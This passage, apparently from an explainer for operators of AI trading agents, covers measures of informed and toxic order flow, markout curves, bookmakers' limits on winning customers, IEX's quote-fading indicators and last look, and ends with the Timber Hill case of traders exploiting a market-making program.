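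Fos gives two explanations. The first is that an activist can wait for days when many uninformed traders are active, and does most of its buying then. In Kyle's model, more uninformed trading lowers price impact, so an informed trader who buys only on those days will be present when measured price impact is low.

The second explanation is that activists often place limit orders, which stand in the market at a fixed price until someone accepts them. Suppose uninformed traders start 500 purchases and 500 sales of one share each, and an activist's limit orders absorb 100 of the sales. The activist has bought 100 shares, but the trade record shows 500 purchases and 500 sales, with no imbalance. The activist also earns part of the spread instead of paying it. Fos reports that activists used limit orders especially heavily before they reached the 5 percent threshold.

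Cornell and Sirri (1992) studied an older case with a similar result. They used court records to identify illegal insider trades made before the brewer Anheuser-Busch bid for the food company Campbell Taggart in 1982. According to Collin-Dufresne and Fos, the shares became easier to trade while the insiders were active.

These results apply most clearly to information that stays valuable for weeks. A customer whose news feed is two seconds ahead can't wait for a busy day, and will usually have to accept the agent's price rather than place a limit order that may not be filled. Kenneth Ahern's study of illegal insider trades, *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (2020), supports this distinction. When the inside information was short-lived, the absolute imbalance between purchases and sales and a tendency for imbalances to reverse direction were both reliably related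 to insider trading. When it was long-lived, none of the measures Ahern tested detected insider trading reliably. The study covers only trades that investigators uncovered, and insiders who escape detection may trade more carefully.

*Informed Trading Intensity* (Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev, 2024) trains a machine-learning model on trades known to be informed. The model learns how informed trading varies with combinations of volume and volatility, without assuming a formula or that informed trading must make a market more one-sided or harder to trade in. The resulting measure rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news. However, training requires many confirmed informed trades, and a model trained on one kind of informed trader may miss another. An operator whose agent trades currencies or event contracts could not simply reuse a model trained on US shares.

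### What an imbalance can tell an agent

Unlike researchers who must infer trade direction from price changes, an agent that fills orders itself knows which side started each of its trades. It can also avoid the effect of trading speed by dividing its orders into groups of equal volume without using time bars. It still has to decide how much imbalance is normal.

Suppose the agent groups equal-sized orders into buckets of 20. If customers buy or sell at random, the average imbalance is 0.18. If 20 percent of them are informed and all trade in the same direction within a bucket, the average rises to 0.24. The agent could notice that difference over 50 or more buckets. But if no customer is informed and each one splits its order into four consecutive pieces, a bucket holds only five separate decisions. The average imbalance is then 0.375, so uninformed customers who split their orders look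 more suspicious than informed customers who don't.

When orders carry no names, the agent can't tell which ones are pieces of the same larger trade. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a study of trading speed and the market maker's spread, therefore treats the order imbalance as an upper bound on informed trading and compares it with randomised data. This is sensible for an agent whose customers are in a hurry. Even the upper bound fails for patient traders who use limit orders, as it did for the activist, whose 100 purchases left a balanced record.

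Prices after the trades add useful evidence. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which looks for leaked information in prediction markets, argues that the choice between PIN, VPIN and Kyle's λ matters less than how orders and prices move together, which changes when informed traders are present. If a run of purchases pushes the price up and it stays there, the buyers may have known something. If the price soon falls back, a large uninformed order is a better explanation. The agent can make the same distinction by averaging markouts over all its anonymous orders, which also directly measures how much it is losing.

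Order imbalance can be measured before markouts are available. A run of purchases leaves a market maker short the asset and exposed if the price rises, whether or not the buyers are informed. That can justify quoting more cautiously to everyone for a while, but not accusing a particular customer, because the measure describes a period of trading and contains no information about any one customer. A normal reading is equally weak evidence that nobody is exploiting the agent.

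An operator can test an imbalance measure on the agent's past trades. The measure is worth using if the agent's markouts after high readings were worse than its trading volume and recent price volatility alone would have predicted. VPIN failed a similar test on the E-mini contract, but the researchers were testing whether it predicted volatility. A test of whether it predicts a market maker's own losses could give a different result.

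## Toxicity measures for known counterparties

A dealer that knows its clients can track each one separately, which is not possible with VPIN and other measures of anonymous order flow. Currency brokers and bookmakers compare the price of each client's deals with later market prices and look for clients who repeatedly deal just before the price moves in their favour.

### How to build and read a markout curve

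A markout curve shows the dealer's average markout on one client's deals at several delays, such as one second, ten seconds, one minute and five minutes. Larger deals should count for more in the average, so that many small losing deals cannot hide a few large winning ones.

The table gives invented curves for four clients of the agent that quotes $99 and $101 around a market price of $100. Each figure is the agent's average gain per share, in dollars.

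| Client | At the deal | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades for unrelated reasons | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Has a faster news feed | +1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Has better research | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Places very large orders | +1.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.80 | +1.00 |

Every curve starts at half the spread. The curve for the client with the news feed drops within a second and stays down, because the price has moved permanently. The client with better research looks harmless after ten seconds but costs the agent just as much as the news-feed client after five minutes. The large orders push the price temporarily, so they hurt an agent that closes its position after a second but not one that can wait five minutes. The most important delay is therefore how long the agent usually holds a position.

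Slow exploitation takes far more data to detect than fast exploitation. If prices move at random, their typical movement grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times as large after 1,000 seconds as after ten. The agent therefore needs 100 times as many deals to measure a client's average markout at 1,000 seconds as precisely as at ten.

Cartea and colleagues plot curves of client profit after a trade for two clients of a currency broker on one day in July 2022. One client's median trade was in profit less than half a second after the deal, while the other's stayed at a loss. All else being equal, a broker would prefer the second client, but the first could still be worth dealing with if its trades helped the broker make money elsewhere.

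### Why most trades eventually count as toxic

The two clients' curves come from a study of 462,023 euro–dollar trades that six clients made with LMAX Broker between June and October 2022. The trades were worth €8.3 billion, and one client made two thirds of them. A trade counts as toxic if the client could have reversed it at a profit at any moment within a set time, even if the price then moved straight back.

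A client with no information starts with a loss equal to the spread, s, and breaks even once the price has moved that far in its favour. If the price moves at random, with a typical movement of σ in one second, the probability that this happens within G seconds is

P(toxic) = 2 × (1 − Φ(s / (σ√G)))

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. As G increases, the value in brackets shrinks towards zero and the probability rises towards 100 percent.

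Setting the spread to about 3.1 times the typical one-second movement makes the formula match the toxic share at 70 seconds in the broker's data.

| Time allowed | Toxic trades in the data | Toxic trades from random movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 seconds | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| 10 seconds | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| 20 seconds | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| 30 seconds | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| 70 seconds | 71.0% | 71.0% |

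From about 20 seconds onwards, random movement accounts for nearly all the toxic trades. At one second, the data contain over 30 times as many toxic trades as the formula predicts. One possible reason is that some clients traded just before the price moved. But the formula assumes a constant spread and smooth price changes. Real prices jump and have volatile spells, which would produce extra toxic trades at short delays even if no client was informed.

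The choice of time limit can also reverse a client's ranking. One of the six clients had the highest share of toxic trades at one second (8.3 percent) and the lowest at 70 seconds (63.9 percent).

Markouts at a fixed time avoid much of this problem. If prices move purely at random, half the trades that reach break-even within 70 seconds will be below it again at the 70-second mark. So 71 percent of trades would be classed as toxic, but only about 36 percent would be in profit at that mark. The client's average result would still be a loss equal to the spread, however long the dealer waited to measure it.

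### Predicting toxic trades one at a time

Cartea and colleagues built a model that estimates, as each trade arrives, the probability that it will turn toxic. A broker can then keep the trades that look safe and pass the others on to the wider market.

The model uses 183 inputs. Fifteen describe the moment of the trade, including the order size, the spread, the client's cash and holdings from its dealings with the broker, and the share of its earlier trades that turned toxic. The other 168 describe recent activity using eight statistics, such as volatility and the number of trades the client has made. Each statistic is measured over seven periods on each of three clocks, which count seconds, transactions and volume traded. Adding the transaction and volume clocks did not improve this model's accuracy.

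The researchers trained a neural network on about a month of trades and tested it on trades from 1 August to 21 October. During the test, a method they call PULSE adjusted the network after each outcome, in proportion to its error. If the network had given a trade a 30 percent chance of turning toxic, the error was 0.7 if it did and −0.3 if it didn't. PULSE adjusts only 120 numbers instead of the network's 38,700, so an update and a prediction together take less than a millisecond. The network still has to wait for each outcome, so with a 30-second limit it cannot learn from a trade until 30 seconds later.

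They compared the network with two models that stayed fixed after July: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. They also compared it with a running average of how often past trades had turned toxic, updated in the same way as the network. This average represents the common industry practice of treating toxicity as a trait of the client.

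The accuracy score is the chance that a model rates a random toxic trade as more likely to be toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50 percent. With a 30-second limit, the network scored 62.5 percent, the random forest 56.8 and logistic regression 50.0. The running average also stayed close to 50. At 30 seconds, the share of trades that were toxic ranged only from 50 to 63 percent across the six clients, so a client's average would not have separated the trades well either.

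The network's accuracy held steady through the test, while the random forest's declined. Retraining the random forest every week slowed the decline but did not close the gap. Updating therefore explains part of the network's advantage, and the rest may come from differences between the models.

A score of 62.5 is modest, but it can be worth money when trades are close to break-even. The median toxic trade cost the broker $0.00007 per euro, and the median harmless one earned $0.00008. On a typical trade of €2,000, that is a loss of 14 cents or a gain of 16 cents. If every trade had one of these two results, the broker would break even when 53 percent of trades were toxic.

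In the simulated trading, the network earned the broker more than any other method at every time limit tested, and the trades it passed on to the market would have been the least profitable to keep. However, the researchers reported each method's results at the probability cutoff that earned the most in the test, which a broker could not have known in advance. They also assumed that passing trades on would not move the market. The results are therefore better evidence that the network beat the other methods than of how much a broker would earn by using it.

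### What the client's identity adds

Removing the client's cash, holdings and recent activity from the inputs made predictions much worse. For the busiest client, the network's ability to predict toxic trades fell by nearly 20 percent. A fall of that size from the overall score of 62.5 would make the network's predictions about as good as random guesses.

But for five of the six clients, a network trained only on that client's trades predicted less accurately than one trained on everyone's. The exception was the busiest client, with 312,073 trades. The others had between about 13,000 and 57,000 each, and for them the extra data improved predictions more than specialising did.

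In another test, a network trained on the pooled trades of the broker's 100 largest clients, with no information about who was trading, beat separate networks that had that information. So, at least for this broker, enough data from other clients can more than make up for not knowing who is trading. But with the simplest method, a running average, a separate average for each client worked better than one for all of them, because pooling blurred the differences between clients.

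For an agent's operator, the best design is probably one model for all counterparties, with each counterparty's record among the inputs. Most counterparties will have far fewer than 13,000 deals, and a shared model can make a reasonable prediction for a new counterparty from market conditions and order size.

### An exchange where every account is visible

Brokers' client records are private, but anyone can compile similar records for Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, because every order there carries a permanent account address. Zhai collected the July 2026 record of the exchange's ten busiest markets, in which 147,113 accounts traded $84.3 billion by accepting standing offers.

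Zhai's ten-second markout, measured from the customer's side, is in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

markout = 10,000 × direction × (midpoint ten seconds later − midpoint before) / midpoint before

The direction is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. An account's score is its average markout, weighted by the dollar value of its orders. In the three main markets, 2,314 accounts placed at least 100 qualifying orders between 1 and 10 July. Zhai ranked them by score, fixed the ranking, and checked how the same accounts did over the next ten days.

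| Rank in 1–10 July | Markout, 1–10 July | Markout, 11–20 July | Share of trading, 11–20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | −1.13 | +0.27 | 0.4% |
| Fifth tenth | +0.06 | +0.03 | 0.3% |
| Ninth tenth | +0.96 | +1.09 | 11.0% |
| Top tenth | +2.56 | +2.20 | 25.1% |

The bottom accounts' poor results disappeared, so they had probably been unlucky. The top accounts kept most of their advantage. On a $1,000 order from one of them, the price moved against the market maker by about 22 cents, while half the average spread in these markets was worth 1 to 3 cents. Among accounts with enough orders in both periods, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. Chance variation in the scores would have limited it to about 0.68 even if the accounts' true advantages had not changed.

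The top accounts' markout curve resembles that of the client with a news feed. It was 1.25 basis points after half a second and 2.11 after ten seconds, and was still high after five minutes. Orders that a program had split up and placed on a schedule had a much smaller effect, which faded. The top accounts therefore probably didn't just push prices temporarily, though they may have kept prices up by continuing to trade in the same direction.

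A group of accounts could also look skilled because they all happened to buy before the same price rise. To remove this effect, Zhai subtracted the average markout of other accounts trading the same coin in the same minute. The rankings then became more stable, with a correlation of 0.62.

Zhai also tested whether knowing the accounts helps predict prices. A market maker cannot see who will accept its offer next, but it can see what the top accounts have just traded and which offers they have standing. Adding this information to a simple model based on anonymous data raised the share of one-second price variation it explained from 10.88 to 12.31 percent. Information about other accounts with similar trading activity helped less. The best of 200 such comparison groups added 0.88 percentage points, compared with 1.44 for the top accounts in the same test. The improvement from the top accounts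 also appeared in data from December 2025.

Replacing the simple model of the anonymous data with one made of decision trees helped far more, raising the explained share from 10.88 to 19.48 percent. Adding account information then raised it to 20.65 percent. Zhai did not test whether a market maker could profit from the improvement after fees and delays.

The ranked accounts also made up only 44 percent of trading value from 11 to 20 July, and the rest came from accounts with too little history to score. Of the 231 top accounts, 211 traded again under the same address, so most did not try to escape their record. But one owner can control several addresses, and the ranking cannot connect them.

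### Bookmakers' limits on winning customers

Bookmakers offer prices to named customers, some of whom know more about a match than the bookmaker does. Tracking customers' winnings is a slow way to identify them. Suppose a customer bets at odds that return $2.20 for each dollar staked, on events that really have a 50 percent chance. The customer gains an average of 10 cents per dollar, but wins only half the bets, compared with the 45.5 percent needed to break even. The bookmaker would need about 1,660 bets on average to detect this using the sequential test described earlier with an alarm line of 1,000.

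A bookmaker can identify a skilled customer sooner by comparing the odds the customer took with the final odds before the match. If the odds have fallen to $2.00 by then, the customer got a better price than later bettors could. Bookmakers call this comparison closing line value, and it is a kind of markout. If an ordinary customer beats the final odds half the time and a skilled one does so 80 percent of the time, the same test needs only about 36 independent bets.

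The measure can mislead a bookmaker that uses its own final odds, because if it cuts its odds after every large bet, every customer who bets large amounts will appear to beat the final odds. Other bookmakers' final odds are a safer benchmark, for the same reason that an agent should compute markouts from an outside price.

A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) confirms that bookmakers' limits follow this measure. Customers who consistently beat the final odds were more likely to have their maximum bet lowered, and those who did not were more likely to have it raised. By December 2024, the bookmakers had limited 0.64 percent of accounts in the state, and about 70 percent of the limited accounts could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum.

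Limits are more common in Britain. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) gives figures that the country's gambling regulator collected from large online bookmakers. The bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million active accounts, or 4.31 percent, for commercial reasons. They had closed some of these accounts, but more often they had lowered the maximum bet, usually to less than a tenth of the normal amount.

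Of the restricted accounts, 46.78 percent were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42 percent of all active accounts. Bookmakers had restricted about 8 percent of winning accounts and 3 percent of losing ones, so most winners faced no restrictions.

*As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, points out that more than half of the restricted customers were losing money. Bookmakers may still have picked the right people, because a bookmaker that relies on closing odds will restrict a skilled customer who is losing through bad luck and leave a lucky winner alone. But careless restrictions would also catch many losing customers, and the two explanations cannot be told apart from the published figures.

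Bookmakers could check whether they were right to limit a customer, because limited customers still place bets, and bookmakers can compare those bets with the final odds. They seem to do this rarely. When the Massachusetts Gaming Commission collected data again after six months, most customers' limits were the same, even where their record against the final odds had changed substantially. The memo suggested requiring a manual review of every limited customer twice a year.

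Restrictions also give skilled customers a reason to hide, and Rhodes warns that they may lead people to bet through several accounts or with illegal bookmakers. The number of restricted accounts is already a poor guide to the number of people affected. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* cites a survey in which 31.8 percent of respondents reported a restriction on at least one account within the past year, though respondents were probably keener bettors than most.

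Massachusetts has since approved a rule that bookmakers must notify customers within 48 hours of limiting their bets, according to InGame. The notice helps customers who do not understand why a bet was refused, but skilled bettors can also use it to decide when to switch to another account.

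## Quote fading and other ways to limit losses

An operator that finds toxic flow still has to decide how the agent should respond. Bookmakers mostly cut the maximum bet. An agent can also widen its spread, move its price, delay incoming orders, pass trades on or refuse them. Quote fading means moving, shrinking or withdrawing an offer when a loss-making deal looks likely.

### What each response costs

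Suppose the agent that quotes $99 and $101 trades one share with each of 90 customers. It gains $1 on each of the 60 uninformed customers and loses $3 on each of the 30 informed ones, so it loses $30 in total. Suppose also that a warning signal precedes 80 percent of the informed orders and 20 percent of the uninformed ones.

| Response | Agent's total | Effect on the 60 uninformed customers |
|---|---|---|
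| Do nothing | −$30 | None |
| Widen the spread from $2 to $2.67 | $0 | All pay 33 cents more |
| Halve the size of every trade | −$15 | All get half of what they wanted |
| After a warning, move the price $1 against the customer | +$6 | 12 pay $1 more |
| Delay all orders, so that the price updates before 80% of the informed ones arrive | +$42 | All wait |
| After a warning, pass the trade on to the market at no profit | +$30 | None |
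| After a warning, refuse the trade | +$30 | 12 get no trade |

Halving every trade only halves the loss. Size limits work better when informed customers want larger trades than other customers do. The agent earns the most here with the delay, because the delay stops most informed orders without turning away any uninformed customers. But it works only against information that is about to reach the agent anyway. It doesn't stop a customer whose research will prove right in five minutes, because that customer loses nothing by waiting a fraction of a second.

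An agent that passes trades on earns as much as one that refuses them, and it serves every customer, but whoever sells to it in the wider market takes the $3 loss instead. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites work by Battalio and Holden on dealers who keep the retail orders they can easily identify and send the rest elsewhere. The market that receives those other orders then faces a larger share of informed traders.

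The table also assumes that the agent can pass trades on without moving the market price. *Unwinding Toxic Flow with Partial Information* (Barzykin, Boyce and Neuman, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a bank's trading desk that collects client orders and decides how much of the resulting position to keep and how much to trade away. The desk cannot directly observe toxicity, which in the model means a persistent one-sided tendency in the orders that hurts the desk. Each trade the desk makes in the market worsens its own price. Other traders may also notice that the desk is selling, sell before it finishes and buy back more cheaply afterwards.

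That reaction markedly affected the desk's results even when it was weak. Having to estimate toxicity from the order flow mattered much less, lowering results by under 0.1 percent in every scenario tested. However, the desk already knew from past data how toxicity tends to change during the day. An agent in a new market would not know this and could do considerably worse.

### The crumbling quote indicator

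The US stock exchange IEX has a public quote-fading rule that targets latency arbitrage, the practice of trading at an out-of-date price before the person offering it can update it. Suppose buyers on several exchanges bid $10.00 for a share, and the bids on some exchanges then fall to $9.99. A fast trader sees the change, sells at $10.00 to a buyer on IEX who has not reacted yet, and buys the share back for $9.99.

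IEX slows this trader down with a speed bump, a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Price data from other exchanges does not pass through the coil, so IEX can react to a price change before the fast trader's order arrives.

The crumbling quote indicator predicts when the best bid in the market is about to fall or the best offer is about to rise. The version that the SEC approved for displayed orders in 2020 used a formula to turn recent quotes into a score, and the indicator switched on when the score passed a threshold. IEX replaced it in 2022. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2025) describes the current version, which has nine rules. Their inputs include the best bid and offer on eleven exchanges, the number of shares available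 at those prices, the previous values of both, and the spread.

Any one of the nine rules can switch the indicator on for one side of the market in one stock. Each rule has an activation value, which starts at 0.5 every morning and changes with the rule's performance during the day. A rule can switch the indicator on only while this value is above a set threshold. The indicator switches off after two milliseconds unless a rule triggers it again.

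A D-Limit order is an order that IEX reprices when the indicator switches on. In the example, it works like this:

1. A buyer places a D-Limit order at $10.00, which other traders can see.
2. Bids on other exchanges start to disappear, and a fast trader sends IEX an order to sell at $10.00.
3. While that order is in the coil, the indicator switches on and IEX lowers the buyer's price to $9.99.
4. The fast trader's order arrives and finds no buyer at $10.00.

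The D-Limit order then stays at $9.99, even if the warning was false, and goes to the back of the queue at that price. Sell orders work likewise, but move up by a cent.

### The dispute over D-Limit

The SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2020) cites IEX's evidence that in September 2019 the indicator was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007 percent of trading hours. During those moments, IEX received 33.7 percent of the orders seeking an immediate trade, and 24 percent of its displayed volume traded.

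The 0.007 percent figure weights rarely traded and busy stocks equally. When stocks are weighted by volume, the indicator was on for 0.025 percent of the day, which is a fairer figure to compare with a share of volume. Trading in those moments was still almost 1,000 times as intense as if it had been spread evenly over the day.

Concentrated trading is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears from that number, because a large ordinary order can itself move prices. Citadel Securities, a high-frequency trading firm that handles about 40 percent of US retail share trading, raised this objection and reported that the indicator was on when 15 percent of its retail-related orders reached IEX in May 2020. When Citadel buys a large number of shares, it splits the order across several exchanges. Purchases that happen first on other exchanges can look like a crumbling quote, causing the D-Limit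 order on IEX to move before Citadel's last piece arrives.

The SEC replied that brokers can time the pieces to reach every exchange at once, as they already do to allow for different distances. It also noted that Citadel typically buys shares for its own account and then sells them to the retail customer, so Citadel controls the timing. In the SEC's view, Citadel had shown a correlation but not that its orders switched the indicator on. Chance cannot explain the 15 percent, since IEX put the odds of a randomly timed order arriving in such a moment at about one in 5,000. But the figure is consistent with both accidental triggering and deliberate timing.

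Evidence about who was trading supports IEX's case. In November 2019, three firms accounted for 55 percent of the trading against displayed orders while the indicator was on, compared with 13 percent of IEX's total volume. Nasdaq, a rival exchange, argued that a problem with three firms did not justify penalising everyone behind the other 45 percent. Large asset managers supported the proposal and said that fear of latency arbitrage discouraged them from displaying orders.

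IEX also reported that the indicator correctly predicted the direction of the next price change in 75.5 percent of cases, weighted by volume, between January and April 2020. The rest were false warnings, which can prevent trades that both sides wanted. The SEC accepted that drawback and approved D-Limit in August 2020, expecting it to encourage investors to display more orders.

Citadel asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the SEC's decision and lost in July 2022. Judge Walker (2022), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote that the concentration of 24 percent of displayed trading in 0.007 percent of the day was substantial evidence of latency arbitrage. Because the court gives the SEC "great deference" on technical questions, the ruling establishes that the SEC's decision was reasonable, but not that D-Limit improved the market.

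The court also explained why the SEC could approve D-Limit after rejecting a delay proposed by another exchange, Cboe EDGA.

| | Cboe EDGA's proposal | IEX's D-Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 4 milliseconds | 0.35 milliseconds |
| Who waits | Only traders accepting a quote | Everyone who sends an order |
| When quotes can escape | All day, at the market maker's choice | Only when the published rule switches on |
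| Evidence of latency arbitrage on the exchange | None | IEX's trading data |

Between January and March 2025, the indicator predicted 47 percent of the price changes that hurt standing orders, meaning falls in the best bid and rises in the best offer. The earlier 75.5 percent was the share of warnings that were right. Neither number measures whether investors now display more orders, which was the SEC's main reason for approval. Another exchange, NYSE American, copied an early version of the indicator for one of its order types but removed it in 2024.

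### A published fading rule, step by step

In June 2025 IEX added the quote imbalance indicator for traders who would accept fewer trades in return for better-timed ones. It uses many of the same inputs as the crumbling quote indicator but has only three rules. For a buy order in a stock with a spread of one cent or less, it switches on if any of these is true:

log(shares offered) − log(shares bid for) > 0.4

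sum of (change in offers − change in bids) over the last 10 milliseconds > 20 round lots

best bid price × shares bid for < $1,000

The rules count only shares at the best prices. If the best bid stays the same, the change in bids is the new number of shares minus the old number. If the best bid rises, all the shares at the new price count as added, and if it falls, all the shares at the old price count as lost. Offers are treated the same way, except that a lower offer is the improvement. For wider spreads, the first threshold is 0.7, and the second rule covers 100 milliseconds with a threshold of zero.

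Suppose buyers bid $10.00 for 3,000 shares, sellers offer 3,200 at $10.01, and a round lot is 100 shares. With natural logarithms, the first rule gives 0.06, so the indicator is off. Within ten milliseconds, the bids shrink to 1,800 shares and the offers grow to 4,200. The first rule now gives 0.85, above its limit of 0.4. The second gives 1,000 − (−1,200) = 2,200 shares, above its limit of 2,000. Either result alone would switch the indicator on.

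The indicator affects only certain hidden orders, not D-Limit orders. These hidden orders normally wait at a slightly worse price than the best in the market but can trade at a better one. While the indicator is on, they stay at the worse price.

In tests on data from early 2025, the new indicator caught 58 percent of harmful price changes, compared with 47 percent for the crumbling quote indicator. But it would be on for about two and a half hours of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, for an average of 0.4 seconds at a time. One-second markouts on the two types of hidden order improved by 7.9 and 11.2 percent of the spread. IEX chose the thresholds by testing them on past data, and these results would be too favourable if they came from the same months. Under the SEC notice, the rule became effective in June 2025 without a separate approval order, and IEX had 90 days to announce a start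 date.

IEX has also extended quote fading to options, whose prices depend on the price of an underlying share. When the share price moves, an option quote can immediately become out of date. IEX describes a risk control that estimates when this has happened and cancels or reprices the quote. Only market makers can use it, and they can choose it for each quote, whereas D-Limit is open to all members.

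The SEC approved the options exchange in September 2025, and Citadel went to court again. In May 2026 a second federal appeals court ruled against it in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Judge Rosenbaum, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026), the court found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that IEX's software targets it accurately. OPRA (2026), which distributes US options prices, gave 2 October 2026 as the planned start of trading. On 5 October, the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

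### Last look in currency markets

In currency markets, some dealers use a more severe defence called last look. When a client asks to trade at the quoted price, the dealer holds the request briefly and can reject it if the market price moves against the dealer in that time.

Last look can hurt uninformed clients if the dealer rejects only the trades that would lose money. Suppose a dealer offers to sell at $101 when the market price is $100, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $2 during the hold. If it falls to $98, the dealer accepts and gains $3. If it rises to $102, the dealer refuses, and the client has to buy elsewhere at $103. The dealer's average gain per request is $1.50, up from $1 without last look. The client pays $3 above the market price when the price falls and $1 above it when the price rises, so the client's average cost doubles from $1 to $2.

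A check that works in both directions avoids this. If the dealer rejects every request when the market price has moved more than $1 either way, the client trades at a new price of $99 or $103, still $1 above the market price. The dealer would also reject the customer who buys seconds before the price reaches $104, so it is just as well protected.

Critics also object that the request reveals what the client wants. During the hold, a dealer could buy for its own account before the client does and push up the price the client eventually pays. Under the FX Global Code, a voluntary standard for currency trading, dealers should disclose how they use last look and use it to check price and validity. In 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over a last-look system that rejected trades likely to lose the bank money. Barclays had given clients vague or technical explanations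 for the rejections.

An AI agent has a form of last look if a person must approve its deals before they become binding. If that person blocks only deals that have turned bad for the agent since it agreed to them, honest counterparties bear the same hidden cost. The operator can avoid this by cancelling deals after large price moves in either direction, or by stating in advance that every price is provisional.

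### How much protection a shorter exposure buys

Unlike refusing trades, updating prices faster doesn't require the agent to judge who is informed. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, published in October 2026, measures the two defences on the same scale. It studies four cryptocurrency pools, programs that quote prices automatically and must fill every order that meets their terms. Their prices can stay out of date for about twelve seconds, while traders can watch a faster market elsewhere.

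The study measured how far the price on the exchange Binance moved over different periods between June and August 2026. The average move was 1.880 hundredths of a percent over twelve seconds and 0.292 over one second. Reducing the time a quote is exposed from twelve seconds to one therefore cuts the expected price move by 84.5 percent. A market maker that still took twelve seconds could match this only by rejecting a large enough share of informed orders:

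required rejection rate = 1 − expected loss at one second / expected loss at twelve seconds

When informed traders are rare, the saving is 1 − 0.292/1.880, or 84.5 percent. The standard assumption of normally distributed price changes would give only 71.1 percent. The real saving is larger because the price did not change in 73 percent of seconds, so a quote exposed for only one second is usually still correct.

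The 84.5 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the market maker never rejects an uninformed order. A screen that good would score at least 84.5 on the accuracy measure used for the currency broker's neural network, which scored 62.5. The two studies cover different markets and define harmful trades differently, but the gap suggests that an operator should shorten exposure before relying on a screen to identify informed customers.

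The study compares faster and slower price updates and did not test a speed bump. A speed bump can protect the agent in the same way if the delay gives it time to update its price before an order takes effect. The saving is per trading opportunity and assumes the mix of customers stays the same. Faster updates can attract more arbitrage, and the study cites simulations in which one-second updates raised the number of arbitrage trades by 535 percent.

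An agent that negotiates by message may be exposed for much longer. Suppose it reads a market price, takes ten seconds to write an offer and leaves the offer open for a minute. A counterparty can then accept an offer based on a price up to 70 seconds old. If prices move at random, letting the offer expire after ten seconds instead of 60 cuts the typical price move between the reading and the expiry by 47 percent. An honest counterparty has less time to decide but knows the deadline in advance.

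### Limits on quote fading

US rules require market makers to honour the prices they display. SIFMA, a securities industry group, argued that these rules contain no exception for rare fading. The SEC answered in the Federal Register that a quote can be firm even if it changes before someone reaches it, since any trader can cancel an order in time. An agent subject to such rules can therefore change its displayed price before an order arrives, but it cannot inspect the order and then refuse it, a practice known as last look.

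Fading can also remove offers when customers most need them. In March 2020, as the pandemic shook markets, IEX's indicator was on for 0.125 percent of the day, weighted by volume. This was about 29 seconds, five times as long as in September 2019. The increase was small in absolute terms, but the indicator then affected only certain hidden orders on IEX because the SEC had not yet approved D-Limit, so the figure doesn't show how customers would fare if displayed offers faded in a crisis. Critics warned that offers could vanish together if other exchanges adopted similar rules. The indicator uses quotes from other exchanges, so if those quotes also faded automatically, one withdrawal could set off the next. The SEC did not test this and said it would judge any similar proposal separately.

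A counterparty may also trigger a fade on purpose, especially if the rule is public. In the example for the quote imbalance indicator, a trader could switch the indicator on for buy orders by adding an offer of 2,100 shares at the best price, then cancel the offer milliseconds later. Competing hidden buyers would then stop bidding their best prices. The trader risks someone accepting the offer before it is cancelled, and regulators treat orders placed to mislead others as market manipulation. An agent that bargains privately may have no regulator watching for false enquiries or small orders meant to change its price.

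The design of the fade can limit what such a trader gains. If an agent responds to suspicious buying by raising both its prices, a counterparty can sell to it at the higher bid, as in the round trips described earlier. If the agent raises only the price at which it sells, the counterparty has no higher bid to sell at. After a false alarm, an honest buyer who arrives at that moment still pays more or goes elsewhere, so the agent can lose sales.

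## Trading programs exploited in real markets

### The Timber Hill case

Timber Hill, a broker that specialised in automated trading, ran a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two day traders who did not know each other made money from the same flaw in the program. The Supreme Court's judgment, Norges Høyesterett (2012), omits their names, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

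The program offered to buy and sell all day in shares that few people traded. After every trade it moved both its prices, however many shares had changed hands. This broke Huberman and Stanzl's condition that a trade's lasting effect on the price must be proportional to its size. The flaw was easy to find. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

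The traders worked in three phases:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's ask, and the program raised both its prices.
2. They bought a few shares at the new ask, fewer than the program was offering. The program withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both prices again. They repeated this until the bid was high enough.
3. They sold all the shares back to the program at the raised bid. It lowered its prices as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

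They also did the reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales, then buying back at a lower price. They often completed the full sequence in only a few minutes, because other people's orders could disrupt it.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances, which earned 243,000 kroner before fees, and the other with 30, which earned 156,442 kroner. The combined earnings were roughly $75,000 at the time. The average instance earned about 5,500 kroner, and a few lost money.

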